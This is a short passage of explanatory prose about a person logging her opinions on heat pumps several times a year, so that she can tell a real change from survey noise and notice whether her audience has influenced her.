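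The records wouldn't show why her opinion had changed, and a single comparison would mean little, given how much people's answers varied between surveys in the Leipzig experiment. Several entries a year would help her separate a real trend from a passing mood. The reasons may be more useful than the number. If her opinion has changed and she can't cite new evidence about heat pumps, she has grounds to suspect that her audience influenced her.
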